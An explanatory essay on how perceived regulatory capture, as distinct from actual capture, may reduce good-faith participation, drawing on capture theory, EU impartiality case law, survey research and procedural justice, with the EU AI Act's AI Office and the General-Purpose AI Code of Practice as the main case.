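# The appearance of undue influence: how perceived regulatory capture affects participation, with the EU AI Act as the main case

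## What is an appearance of undue influence, and how does it differ from capture?

Regulatory capture is industry influence that turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the firms a regulator oversees. An appearance of undue influence is much easier to find, because it requires only visible facts, such as a closed meeting or an adviser's shares in a company, from which a reasonable observer could infer improper influence. The two can occur together, or either can occur alone. Some argue that the appearance does harm even without capture, because people who think a regulator favours its largest firms stop dealing with it in good faith.

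Suppose a regulator is writing a safety rule for an industry of three large firms and forty small ones. Officials meet privately with the three large firms, then adopt the same rule they would have adopted without the meeting. The owner of a small firm later reads about the meeting in a newspaper. The meeting didn't make the rule any worse for the public, but the owner has no way of knowing that. The owner knows only that the large firms had a private meeting with officials and that the rule seems acceptable to those firms.

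### How scholars define capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of capture its modern form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which the government then runs mainly for the industry's benefit. Stigler named four ways an industry can profit from the state's power to coerce, which no firm lawfully has: cash subsidies, barriers against newcomers, rules that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and fixed prices. He expected firms to prefer barriers to cash, since they would have to share a subsidy with any new entrants. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US agency that licensed airlines, which had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

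Stigler inferred capture by looking at who gained from regulation. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found looser limits where the average railway haul was longer. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances, so he took the pattern as a sign of the railways' influence. In *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Carrigan and Coglianese relay another explanation. States with long railway hauls may have had fewer people per square mile, so heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people there. A regulator who cared only about the public could have produced the same limits. They add that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, and that he assumed private and public interests conflict without showing it.

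With this problem in mind, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly. It occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers a law or its application away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore do three things: state what the public interest required, in terms that evidence or argument could refute; show that policy moved away from it; and show that the industry intended that move and, through its actions, caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss admit that this standard may miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are far more common.

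Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under "weak" capture, the industry reduces a rule's benefit, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under "strong" capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced entirely. Capture can also mean less regulation. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive" capture when firms get rules loosened or left unenforced, and they think most of the alarm in recent decades has been about this kind.

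"The public interest" is hard to define. In ProMarket, an online publication about competition and regulation, Carpenter suggested inferring it from the statutes that elected legislators have passed. That gives an investigator a standard to check against, though it does not help much where the statute is vague or where firms helped to shape it.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024), the fullest treatment in AI policy, lists 15 mechanisms of industry influence, from lobbying to funding academics. It counts these as capture only if they lead to a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. Some influence improves the rules, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies hold, especially in AI. If an engineer shows officials that a required test does not work and they fix it, the company's influence has benefited the public. A bad rule that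 officials write without industry influence is a policy failure, but not capture. The harmful outcome may be in a rule's content, an agency's structure or its enforcement, for example when an agency is more lenient with some firms than with others.

Interviews by Wei and colleagues show how hard the outcome test is to apply. In early 2024 they asked experts in 17 interviews what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, and the experts named 14 different goals. People who disagree about what a rule is for will disagree about whether industry has distorted it, even if they agree on the facts. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, although many worried about the amount of industry influence. The sample was small, and the researchers approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models.

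*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "capture" more loosely. It lists 27 mechanisms that enable capture, including lobbying and private meetings, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. It does not measure how far capture actually occurs. Under this scheme, the meeting with the three firms could count as an instance even though the rule came out the same. The result also depends on who reads the article. The owner of the small rival has one newspaper story and no codebook, but even the two annotators who read each article with a shared codebook often disagreed. Before they discussed their differences, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had no mechanism in common in 35.

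### Access, influence, capture and belief

Four things need separate names, because evidence for one often passes for evidence of another.

*Access* is the opportunity to reach the people who decide. It becomes preferential when some affected parties have it and others lack it, which calendars and meeting registers can show. One of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission figures held in 2023 were with the AI industry. That percentage is evidence about access, but it doesn't show whether any of the meetings changed a decision.

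*Influence* means that a decision came out differently because of what somebody said or did. Showing this requires knowing what the officials would have decided otherwise, which nobody can learn from meeting registers. The European Union's *Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking* (2025), a note to the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy), calls corporate influence "undue" when companies use power excessively or improperly, in a way that is disproportionate, contrary to the evidence or harmful to other legitimate interests. The note also raises a concern about private lobbying, because other parties cannot rebut arguments they never hear. This concern applies even when the arguments are sound.

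*Capture* adds the harm to the public interest and, for Carpenter and Moss, the industry's intent.

*Belief in capture*, or perceived capture, is a fact about observers. It can vary between observers, and the way to measure it is to ask them. It differs from an allegation, which people may make without believing it. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture in AI policy, particularly those from companies with something to gain. A finding by a court or an ombudsman differs from both because the court or ombudsman has examined evidence.

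In the example of the three firms, there was preferential access but no influence or capture. Whether the small rivals believe there was capture depends on how they interpret the newspaper story.

A regulator may or may not be captured, and people may or may not believe that it is, which makes four combinations. Carpenter and Moss provide historical material for the top row of the table, but neither case amounts to proof.

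| | Observers believe the regulator is captured | Observers do not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Captured** | The Civil Aeronautics Board, if its critics in the 1975 Senate hearings were right | The railway commission that the lawyer Richard Olney foresaw in 1892, with supervision in name only and a satisfied public |
| **Not captured** | The regulator that met three firms in private, once the newspaper story is out | The same regulator with the same rule, after an open hearing that small rivals and consumer groups attended |

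The airline case is the closest Carpenter and Moss can find to fully demonstrated capture in the United States. In 1975 a senior Justice Department official told senators that the Civil Aeronautics Board's fault lay in its discretion and how it used it, and that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they oversaw. Even so, Carpenter and Moss say proof of the airlines' own action and intent remains elusive.

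Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railway regulator. He wrote that the Commission would quiet the "popular clamor" for supervision and would lean towards the railways' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as evidence of capture, contains only a prediction by an interested party. It gives strong reason to suspect capture but doesn't show that capture occurred.

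The claim that appearances do harm on their own concerns regulators in the lower left cell, which are not captured but are believed to be. A regulator that is both captured and believed to be captured, in the cell above, may lose people's cooperation too, but the capture itself could be the cause. Real examples of the lower left cell are hard to confirm, because that requires proving that no capture took place. Early US broadcast regulation is a candidate, since Carpenter and Moss think some scholars diagnosed capture there after only a cursory look at the record. However, weak evidence of capture does not show that there was none.

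### Legitimacy as a standard and as a belief

Carpenter and Moss write that widespread belief in capture understandably weakens public trust in government, but they do not test this claim. Testing it requires specifying what kind of legitimacy is at risk.

Philosophers mostly use legitimacy as a moral standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) cites John Rawls for the view that a legitimate state can justify its use of coercive power, and Joseph Raz for the view that a legitimate authority actually has the right to rule that it claims. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe in its authority, whether or not their reasons are good. A regulator can meet the moral standard even if people don't believe in its authority, as in the example of the regulator with the three guests.

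The two senses are connected. The political theorist David Beetham argued, against Weber, that power is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of people's beliefs, not merely because they believe it is legitimate. The small rival's owner probably has a view about how officials ought to behave, such as that they shouldn't give the biggest firms private hearings, and judges the regulator by it. The owner may be wrong about how the meeting affected the rule but right that the meeting broke that standard.

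*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the moral sense of legitimacy to the EU's AI Act. Rost asks whether the arrangement gives public reasons that those subject to it could reasonably accept, and rates its legitimacy "strained", partly because private standards bodies turn values such as fairness into technical specifications. This rating is one analyst's judgement of the institutions. The paper includes no survey of companies or citizens, so it does not measure the Act's *perceived legitimacy*, the belief that an authority has the right to decide and that people should accept its decisions.

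Political scientists who study the EU divide legitimacy by where in the process it arises. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, takes two of the categories from Fritz Scharpf and adds a third:

- *Input legitimacy* comes from participation and representation: citizens vote, make demands and get a response.
- *Output legitimacy* comes from results, that is, from policies that solve the problem.
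- *Throughput legitimacy* comes from what happens in between. Schmidt judges it by the efficiency, accountability and transparency of the process and by its openness to consultation. The 2013 journal version by Schmidt adds inclusiveness.

The private meeting affects neither output legitimacy, since the rule is the same, nor input legitimacy, since the legislature that gave the regulator its powers has not changed. Any damage is to throughput legitimacy. The matching term for what people believe is *procedural legitimacy*, the part of perceived legitimacy that rests on how officials made a decision. Schmidt (2019) argues in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* that good process is indispensable but cannot replace output or input legitimacy. Process may matter more for EU institutions than for national ones, though. Schmidt observes that EU institutions rely mainly on output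 and throughput, while input legitimacy comes largely from national politics. An EU regulator whose process looks bad therefore has less of an electoral mandate to fall back on than a national one.

### What people may withhold

Participating in good faith means making an honest effort to give accurate information, argue on the merits and honour the purpose of a commitment. Suspicion could affect several of these behaviours.

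- **Attending.** People come to consultations and working groups, or they decide that the outcome is settled and stay away.
- **Speaking candidly.** A company's engineers can tell officials about a weakness in their own product, or they can send a lawyer with a prepared statement.
- **Signing.** Firms join voluntary commitments or refuse.
- **Complying in spirit.** A firm can do what a rule is for, or only what its wording demands.
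- **Reporting problems.** Staff, rivals and researchers may bring faults to the regulator before anyone asks.

A regulator may not notice when participants become less candid, because candour is harder to measure than attendance or signatures. This would matter because companies are sometimes the main source of evidence for a policy, as the European Union says of its competition rules. Enforcement also depends on information from third parties.

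### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, is one regulator that faces such suspicions. The Act is an EU law of 2024, and the Commission's *AI Act* page describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI in the world. It sorts AI systems by risk, banning some practices, such as social scoring, and regulating high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. Most systems pose little or no risk. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their products, such as the models behind chatbots. A provider, meaning a company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, must document the model and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of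 the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The law states these duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 ("the Code") explains how to meet them. Critics accused the Code's drafting process of favouring industry. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs the Code or one of its chapters (a signatory) can use it to show compliance, while other providers must do so by other means. In both cases the AI Office has compliance discretion, meaning room to decide whom to question, what evidence to accept and when to penalise.

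## Why would an appearance count against a regulator that has done nothing wrong?

The case for holding appearances against an honest regulator starts from the fact that officials with this much discretion use a lot of it where outsiders cannot watch. In the example of the private meeting, the officials could truthfully tell the small firm's owner that the three large firms had changed nothing, but officials who had given in to those firms would say the same.

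### Judging officials from a distance

The political theorist Dennis Thompson developed much of the argument from the case of the Keating Five, US senators who intervened with regulators on behalf of Charles Keating, a savings-and-loan entrepreneur who had given money to their campaigns. One of them, Alan Cranston, objected to people judging his conduct by how it looked and insisted that only he could judge his own motives. Thompson's answer, as Wechsler (2011) summarises it in *Ethics in Congress II*, is that citizens don't know legislators personally and can't be confident about their motives, so legislators must act for the right reasons and also give reasonable assurance that they are doing so. Wechsler adds that nobody could hold Cranston accountable for his conduct if he alone could judge it.

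The same reasoning applies to regulators. Outsiders can judge an authority only by what they can see, so an authority that asks for their trust owes them evidence they can check. Officials who withhold that evidence, or who act in circumstances that give people good reason to suspect favouritism, fail in that duty even if they decide well.

Many people resist the idea that creating an appearance of wrongdoing is itself wrong. Wechsler quotes a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, who said that officials with an appearance problem "have done no wrong". Thompson disagrees, arguing that creating a reasonable belief in wrongdoing is a separate wrong, no less serious than the suspected one. He prefers to call the rule against such appearances a "tendency standard", because it rests on how certain arrangements tend to turn out.

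*Theories of Institutional Corruption* (Thompson, 2018) distinguishes institutional corruption from bribery. In bribery, an official takes a personal gain and performs a favour in return, with a corrupt motive. In institutional corruption, the gain is something the official needs for the job, such as campaign money, and the advantage given in return is usually access to the official. An arrangement can be corrupt in this sense without a corrupt motive, if it tends to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures. Thompson notes that studies have generally found no significant correlation between campaign contributions and legislators' votes, but have found that large contributors get more access. He compares rules against bad appearances to abstinence, because they tell officials to stay out of circumstances that have led to corruption before.

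Large firms may get private meetings with a regulator because of their technical knowledge, which plays the role that campaign money plays for politicians. By Thompson's test, those meetings would be corrupt only if they tended to subvert the regulator's procedures, for example if officials used them to settle questions before a public consultation opened. A single private meeting would not be enough to show such a tendency.

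Mark Warren, another political theorist, argues in *Democracy and Deceit* (2006) that appearances matter because citizens use them to judge whether their trust is warranted in a particular case. Representatives and institutions that fail to support confidence in appearances deprive citizens of the means to take part in that judgement, which Warren considers a corruption of democracy. Rules about appearances usually rest on a different idea, that officials are trustees who must keep the public's trust. Warren calls this idea incomplete and often misplaced when applied to political representatives.

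On Warren's account, an appearance of undue influence harms people's ability to judge, whatever they end up believing. A falsely clean appearance is therefore harmful too, as with the railway commission that Olney hoped would satisfy the public while supervising in name only. Warren was writing about elected representatives, who openly take sides. The trustee idea fits an appointed regulator better because impartiality is part of the job, so a regulator's critics can use either justification.

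In Warren's wider theory, corruption means excluding people from a decision while professing to include them. Thompson thinks this puts too much weight on hypocrisy and misses well-meaning people who act in the open. His own version fits the honest regulator better because it doesn't require anyone to be a hypocrite.

### What courts have made of the idea

English judges reached a similar position in *R v Sussex Justices* (1924). Magistrates had convicted a motorcyclist of dangerous driving after a collision. Their clerk belonged to a solicitors' firm acting for someone who claimed damages from the motorcyclist over the same collision. The clerk joined the magistrates when they retired to decide, but they did not consult him and he did not mention the case. The High Court accepted this but still quashed the conviction. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, said that justice "should manifestly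 and undoubtedly be seen to be done". According to Groves (2009), in *The Rule Against Bias*, the remark signalled the rise of a modern concern with whether courts appear impartial, which is broader than the question of whether they are impartial.

EU law applies this idea to administrators. Article 41(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person the right to have EU institutions and agencies handle their affairs impartially. The courts divide this duty into subjective impartiality, which means that no official shows personal bias, and objective impartiality, which means that the institution offers enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias. A complainant who relies on objective impartiality doesn't have to prove bias, because a legitimate doubt that the institution cannot dispel is enough.

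The leading case is *August Wolff v Commission* (2019), which Oppenhoff & Partner, the winning company's law firm, recounts in *After a 14-year court case* (2019). Germany's medicines authority had refused to renew August Wolff's authorisation for a hormone drug, and the company was fighting the refusal in the German courts. The authority then asked for an EU review of the drug, and the EU committee responsible chose one of the authority's own employees to lead the assessment as rapporteur. The European Commission followed the committee's opinion and severely restricted the drug. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the Commission's decision because of the employee's two roles, without finding that she had been biased.

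The Court of Justice explained in *D & A Pharma* (2024) why it does not ask for proof that experts with conflicting interests influenced the outcome. A company had applied to sell a drug for alcohol dependence, and the European Medicines Agency had consulted a group of experts, two of whom had links to other drug companies. The lower court wanted evidence that these two had swayed the group. The Court of Justice replied that the experts deliberated in confidence, so nobody could establish how much influence each had. It added that the agency's need for the best scientific advice may soften the duty of objective impartiality but cannot remove its essence.

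An association of small butchers and slaughterhouses complained to the Commission that a Danish law gave large slaughterhouses unlawful state aid by setting waste-water charges that fell as volume rose. The Commission rejected the complaint in 2018, and the association sued. The commissioner responsible had been Denmark's economy minister when the law passed, and had promoted the reduction at a press conference. The General Court (2024), the EU's lower court, annulled the Commission's decision. It held that the situation would raise a legitimate doubt in the eyes of third parties "irrespective of her conduct", and that the Commission had offered nothing to dispel it. A commentary published by Wolters Kluwer calls this "a rather rare ground" for annulling a decision.

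These judgments show that an EU body can lose a case over an appearance, but they would not settle the example of the three firms. Each concerned a person with a second role or an outside interest, rather than officials who had only heard from some companies more often than others.

In the United States, the Supreme Court has ruled that access is not corruption. In *Buckley v Valeo* (1976), it considered when Congress may limit political money, which the Court treats as closely tied to free speech. Burke recounts in *The Concept of Corruption in Campaign Finance Law* that the Court accepted only one justification, preventing "corruption and the appearance of corruption", and rejected others, such as giving citizens more equal influence over elections. Later rulings kept the phrase but narrowed its meaning. *Rhetoric and Reality* (2015) describes how the Court in *Citizens United* (2010) separated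 influence, ingratiation and access from corruption, because none of them amounts to trading money for political favours. In this sense, a legislator who sees donors first does not even appear corrupt, although Thompson considers access the typical advantage in institutional corruption.

The Court also asserted that the appearance of influence or access would not make voters lose faith in democracy. *Rhetoric and Reality* tested this and found that the Court was too confident. The Court's narrower definition determines what Congress may regulate, but it isn't evidence of how people react to unequal access.

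### Do perceptions follow the facts?

The reasoning in *Buckley* assumes that people's suspicions respond to what officials and donors do. Persily and Lammie (2004), in *Perceptions of Corruption and Campaign Finance*, checked this against forty years of American opinion surveys. The share of people who called government corrupt fell while "soft money", donations to parties outside the usual federal limits, rose steeply, and the share went up again after Congress banned soft money. People's answers depended more on factors such as their view of the president, the state of the economy, their feelings about taxes and "big government", and how far they trusted other people in general. Income, education and race also mattered somewhat.

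Persily and Lammie found that a large majority of Americans believed campaign money contributed to corruption. They doubted that reform would change this belief, but acknowledged that they could not prove it wouldn't. The long-running surveys asked whether officials were crooked and whether a few big interests ran the government, which is not quite the same as asking about donations. Fewer people might have perceived corruption if soft money had always been illegal, and stronger reforms than the courts or politics allowed might have worked.

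Persily and Lammie's findings are evidence against the claim that appearance rules will raise public confidence. The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group that opposes limits on political money, cites a book by Daron Shaw, Brian Roberts and Mijeong Baek that breaks the reasoning in *Buckley* into three assumptions: that campaign finance laws reduce perceived corruption, that lower perceived corruption increases trust in government, and that greater trust increases participation. Persily and Lammie's evidence bears on the first. If it holds for regulators, an agency could disclose every meeting and still look captured to people who dislike government.

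This evidence does not refute Warren's argument, which is about whether citizens have the means to judge, not whether they use them well. Small firms may also react differently from the public. Survey respondents were judging government in general, while a small firm deals with one regulator over one rule and may know who attended which meeting. This is conjecture, though, and a firm's owner can be as cynical about government as anyone else.

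### Accusations and lost expertise

If a doubt is enough, people with something to gain have a reason to create one. *Colombani v EEAS*, a staff dispute at the EU's diplomatic service, illustrates the risk. *Court annuls appraisal report* (2026), a newsletter from the EU staff union Union Syndicale Bruxelles, describes the case. In February 2021 an official accused several people of harassment, including his immediate superior, and the service opened an inquiry. During the inquiry, the superior wrote the official's annual appraisal, which was satisfactory overall but recorded one failure. The service later closed the inquiry into the superior without further action. In December 2024 the General Court still annulled the appraisal, because the open inquiry had created a legitimate doubt about the superior's impartiality.

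The accusation was not enough by itself. The service could open an inquiry only if the official supplied prima facie evidence, meaning enough to support the claim unless someone rebutted it. The service also had about a year in which it could have reassigned the appraisal. The newsletter's author presumes that the Court would have decided differently if the inquiry had already cleared the superior, but still advises staff who doubt an appraiser's impartiality because of alleged harassment to file their request early enough. This advice is sensible for a real victim, but it would work just as well for someone with a weak case who wanted a different appraiser.

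A company could try to discredit an AI regulator without inventing anything, by publicising its rivals' meetings with officials and keeping quiet about its own.

Strict rules can also drive away people whom a regulator needs. Citeline's *Conflicts Of Interest Delay Leqembi’s EU Approval* reports that Leqembi, an Alzheimer's drug, was the first to have its EU approval process delayed by the *D & A Pharma* ruling. Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts* reports a warning from the European pharmaceutical industry's federation that strict readings of "conflict of interest" could worsen shortages of qualified people as research becomes more specialised. The federation has an obvious interest in saying so, but the problem is real in any field where most of the people who understand a product have worked for someone who makes one. In *Beyond Idealism*, Maletz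 and Herbel make a related complaint against Thompson, that enforcing ethics in government can harm the ethics project itself.

### The reasonable and informed observer

The usual reply to these objections is that an appearance should count only if it would trouble a reasonable person who knew the facts. English judges call this person the "fair-minded and informed observer", whom Groves describes as a mythical member of the general public. The European Patent Office (EPO), which is not an EU body, uses much the same test. Under its case law, an appearance counts if a "reasonable, objective and informed person" would, on the correct facts, reasonably fear that the decision-maker was not impartial. The complaining party's view is important but not decisive. Under the EPO's *Guidelines on General Procedural Matters*, a party must also object as soon as it learns of the reason for its objection,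 and set out facts and arguments.

Correcting the facts can make an apparent conflict of interest disappear. When the Commission refused to authorise a cancer drug from Pharma Mar, the company objected that two of the experts consulted worked for a university institute with ties to a rival product. The General Court agreed in 2020 that the procedure lacked sufficient guarantees. In 2023 the Court of Justice set aside that finding because the lower court had wrongly treated experts from a university hospital as employees of a drug company (IEU Monitoring, 2023).

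The test deals well with rumours and mistaken accusations. It also answers part of Persily and Lammie's criticism. They hoped that judges would not decide cases by "a headcount of the American people", and a judge who applies this test doesn't need a poll. General cynicism about government doesn't count against a particular regulator, because the observer must have a reason connected with the case.

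The test helps less when the accusation is true but selective. An informed observer would also know about the accuser's own meetings, but only if somebody had recorded and published them. Often only the regulator holds the facts that would clear it, so the EU courts leave it to the institution to dispel the doubt. This gives officials a reason to keep records before anyone accuses them. The test also helps little when expertise is scarce. A fully informed person might reasonably worry about an expert with a current interest in a rival product, even if no equally good expert is available.

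Judges also have little to guide them in deciding what this imaginary person would think. Spencer and Theodoridis (2020), in *Appearance of Corruption*, observe that American courts constantly refer to the appearance of corruption but have said very little about what it means. They asked a national sample which behaviour looked corrupt. Such a survey can show what looks corrupt to ordinary people, but it includes the uninformed opinions that the test was meant to exclude.

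The observer is a standard for deciding when a regulator is at fault, and real participants may react differently. The small firm's owner may never see the minutes that would reassure a better-informed person. A regulator could therefore satisfy a court and still receive no responses from small firms to its next consultation.

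## How could suspicion of preferential access reduce good-faith participation?

Suppose the owner of a small firm reads that a regulator met privately with large firms, and is then invited to comment on the regulator's next draft rule. A useful reply would take a week to write and would disclose weaknesses in the firm's own product. Whether or not the regulator is actually captured, the owner might decline because officials seem unlikely to take the reply seriously, or because the private meeting felt like an insult to small firms. The owner might also doubt that the large firms will have to obey the rule, or worry that replying would help the regulator claim the whole industry's support.

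### Futility

People have little reason to write a comment they expect officials to ignore, and many expect theirs to be ignored. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) uses a 2025 survey of people in 33 member countries. On average, 39% thought that taking part in a public consultation had a moderate or significant influence on what government does, and 32% thought a government was likely to adopt the opinions it heard. Only 8% had taken part in a consultation during the past year. Lack of time and money also help explain this low participation, with 21% naming time and 19% naming money as a barrier to having a say.

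*Democratic Backsliding, Political Trust, and Efficacy* links suspicion to futility more directly. In two large surveys, people with little political trust also believed less strongly that they could influence the political system, which helped explain why they voted less and engaged less in politics generally. Organisations may reason similarly. *Policy Influence*, a dissertation chapter on campaigns pressing US agencies to change rules, suggests that groups may decide whether to mobilise the public partly by how likely they think they are to succeed.

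Riker and Ordeshook (1968) set out this reasoning for voters. A person votes if *pB + D > C*, where *p* is the chance that one vote decides the election, *B* is what the voter gains if the preferred side wins, *D* is the value of doing one's duty, and *C* is the cost of voting. Without the duty term, the same rule works for a group deciding whether to answer a consultation. The group takes part if *p × v > c*, where *p* is the chance that its comment succeeds, *v* is what success is worth to the group, and *c* is the cost of commenting.

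### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any real regulator. A change to the draft rule is worth 100 to a group, and commenting costs it 12. The comment has a 0.20 chance of success if the regulator is neutral and 0.02 if the regulator favours the large firms. The group initially puts the probability of favouritism at 0.2, so its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.164. The expected benefit is 16.4, which is more than the cost of 12, so the group comments.

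A newspaper then reports a closed meeting between officials and the large firms. Suppose such meetings are three times as likely if the regulator favours those firms as if it is neutral. By Bayes' rule, the group should triple its odds that the regulator favours them, from 0.25 to 0.75, or a probability of 0.43. The expected benefit of commenting falls to 12.3, and the group still comments. If the group treats a second closed meeting as an independent signal, it triples the odds again, to 2.25, or a probability of 0.69. The expected benefit falls to 7.5, and the group does not comment. With these numbers, the group stops commenting once the probability passes 0.44.

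The table adds a poorer group, for which commenting costs 16, and a richer one, for which it costs 5.

| Closed meetings reported | Believed probability of favouring | Expected benefit | Poorer group (cost 16) | Original group (cost 12) | Richer group (cost 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 16.4 | Comments | Comments | Comments |
| One | 0.43 | 12.3 | Stays away | Comments | Comments |
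| Two | 0.69 | 7.5 | Stays away | Stays away | Comments |

The regulator may have been neutral throughout. In that case the original group's comment had an expected benefit of 20, so the group gave up a net gain of 8, and the officials lost whatever the group could have told them. The group's decision was still reasonable, because a probability of 0.69 left nearly one chance in three that the regulator was neutral, which was too small to justify commenting.

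Whether a group should keep commenting depends heavily on how much a closed meeting reveals about undue influence. If officials met the firms twice about the same technical fault, the second meeting adds little evidence and the group should continue. Private meetings may still matter, however. Yackee (2014), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied off-the-record conversations between lobbyists and US regulators before an agency proposes a rule, when lobbyists may try to shape the proposal or keep an issue off the agenda. A group that waits for the public consultation may arrive after officials have made the main choices.

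Other suspicious signs may be much weaker evidence of favouring. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) examined the "revolving door", through which government staff become lobbyists and lobbyists join government. They used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much wording from public comments US agencies repeated in their final rules, and found no evidence that revolving-door lobbying made groups more successful. Their measure would miss a lobbyist who stopped a rule before anyone drafted it. Still, outsiders are probably too suspicious if they treat every former official on a lobbying team as strong evidence of favouring.

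News coverage adds a bias because newspapers rarely report that officials held no private meeting. Suppose a favouring regulator meets the large firms privately on 90% of occasions and a neutral one on 30%, which keeps the ratio at three to one. An occasion with no private meeting is then seven times as likely under the neutral regulator (70% against 10%). A group that knew of one occasion with a private meeting and one without should lower its estimate of the probability that the regulator favours large firms to about 0.10, half its starting value. A group that updates only on the meetings it reads about will become more suspicious than the facts justify.

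### Disrespect

The calculation above assumes that groups care only about changing the rule. Early research on procedural justice, the study of how people judge the fairness of decision-making, started from a similar view. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker distinguished control over a decision from control over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. They thought people valued the second kind of control because it improved their chances of a good result (reviewed in MacCoun, 2005, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*).

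In the 1980s New Jersey sent small car-accident lawsuits to simple, non-binding arbitration hearings, hoping to relieve its courts. Few such cases had ever reached trial, and the hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% of cases to 45%. Litigants' most common reason for wanting a hearing was to tell their side of the story, which they rated as more important than winning or saving money.

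The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler explain such results by arguing that people infer their standing in a group from how its authorities treat them. People look for neutrality, respect and signs that they can trust the authority. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) describe fair procedures as reassuring people that the group will not exclude them or give them second-class status. If three large firms get a private meeting, the forty small ones could conclude that they do have second-class status. This may discourage an owner from commenting even if a small firm's comment is as likely to succeed as before. In Riker and Ordeshook's terms, the insult lowers *D*, the value of doing one's part, while *p* stays the same.

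In their "fairness heuristic theory", Lind and Kees van den Bos, another psychologist, argue that people who don't know whether an authority deserves trust judge it by how fair it looks. In laboratory experiments, having a say mattered less to people who already knew whether the authority was trustworthy. If this holds for regulators, a meeting that looks bad can do more damage to a new one, such as the AI Office, than to one with a long record.

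Most of this evidence comes from individuals dealing with courts, police or employers, and companies may be less sensitive to how they are treated. Still, professional representatives seem to respond to some of the same things. In the New Jersey study, both lawyers and their clients gave more weight to the quality of treatment than to the money. Tax advisers also cared about dignity in audits, but they were more sensitive to the result than taxpayers were. Fair treatment also matters more in conflicts within a group than between groups, where people give more weight to results. A foreign company that doesn't feel part of the regulator's community may therefore disregard poor treatment and consider only what the rule will cost.

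Resentment may also change attitudes more than behaviour. MacCoun reports a survey of Californians by Tyler and Yuen Huo in which trust in a legal authority and fair treatment predicted whether people accepted its decision (standardised coefficients of 0.46 and 0.32), but barely predicted whether they complied (0.12 and 0.06). Tyler and Huo attribute this to fear of force or punishment, which can make people comply with decisions they don't accept. Nobody punishes a firm for ignoring a consultation, though, so resentment may affect whether firms comment more than whether they obey the rule.

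### Contingent consent

Obeying the spirit of a rule costs a firm more than obeying only its wording, and the firm may accept that cost only if its rivals do too. The political scientist Margaret Levi built a theory of cooperation with government around this condition. In *The Contingencies of Consent* (1997), she argues that citizens are unlikely to feel obliged to comply when they believe officials have ignored their interests or betrayed them. People who would otherwise cooperate also become less willing when they find that others are not contributing.

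Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, distinguishes two forms of cooperation. In *quasi-voluntary compliance*, the law requires something and people do it out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. In *contingent consent*, people agree to something the government can only request, such as volunteering for military service. Levi then sets out what a person will do under different beliefs:

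- People who think the government is neither trustworthy nor legitimate comply only under coercion.
- People who think it is trustworthy comply if they believe it will make free-riders comply too.
- People who think it is both trustworthy and legitimate comply without coercion and without assurance about others.

Levi's example is Canada during the world wars. English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers, while French-speaking Canadians resisted. French speakers thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and they worried, reasonably in Levi's view, that officers would give orders only in English. They also believed that the constitution allowed conscription only if Canada was invaded.

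Suspicion of preferential access weakens both halves of Levi's condition. A small firm's owner who thinks officials favour large firms has less reason to trust those officials, and will probably also expect them to enforce the rule less strictly against large firms. Complying in spirit would then put the small firm at a disadvantage. Candour also becomes risky, because a firm that admits a weakness in its product may face demands that its rivals avoid by keeping quiet. The EU's Code of Practice relies on contingent consent because signing it is voluntary.

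Levi's theory doesn't fully apply to companies. A young man deciding whether to enlist faces a much greater sacrifice than a company deciding whether to hand over test results, and a company's customers and investors may want it to cooperate whatever it thinks of the regulator. Levi warns that non-compliance can be hard to interpret, because it sometimes reflects greed, laziness or ignorance. A firm that says it won't cooperate because the process was rigged may be refusing because it dislikes the rule.

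### Reputation

Organisations also have to consider how their participation will look. A regulator can make its rule seem widely supported by publishing a long list of respondents that includes consumer groups and universities as well as companies, regardless of what they wrote. A consumer group that expects to reject the final rule may prefer to keep its name off the list.

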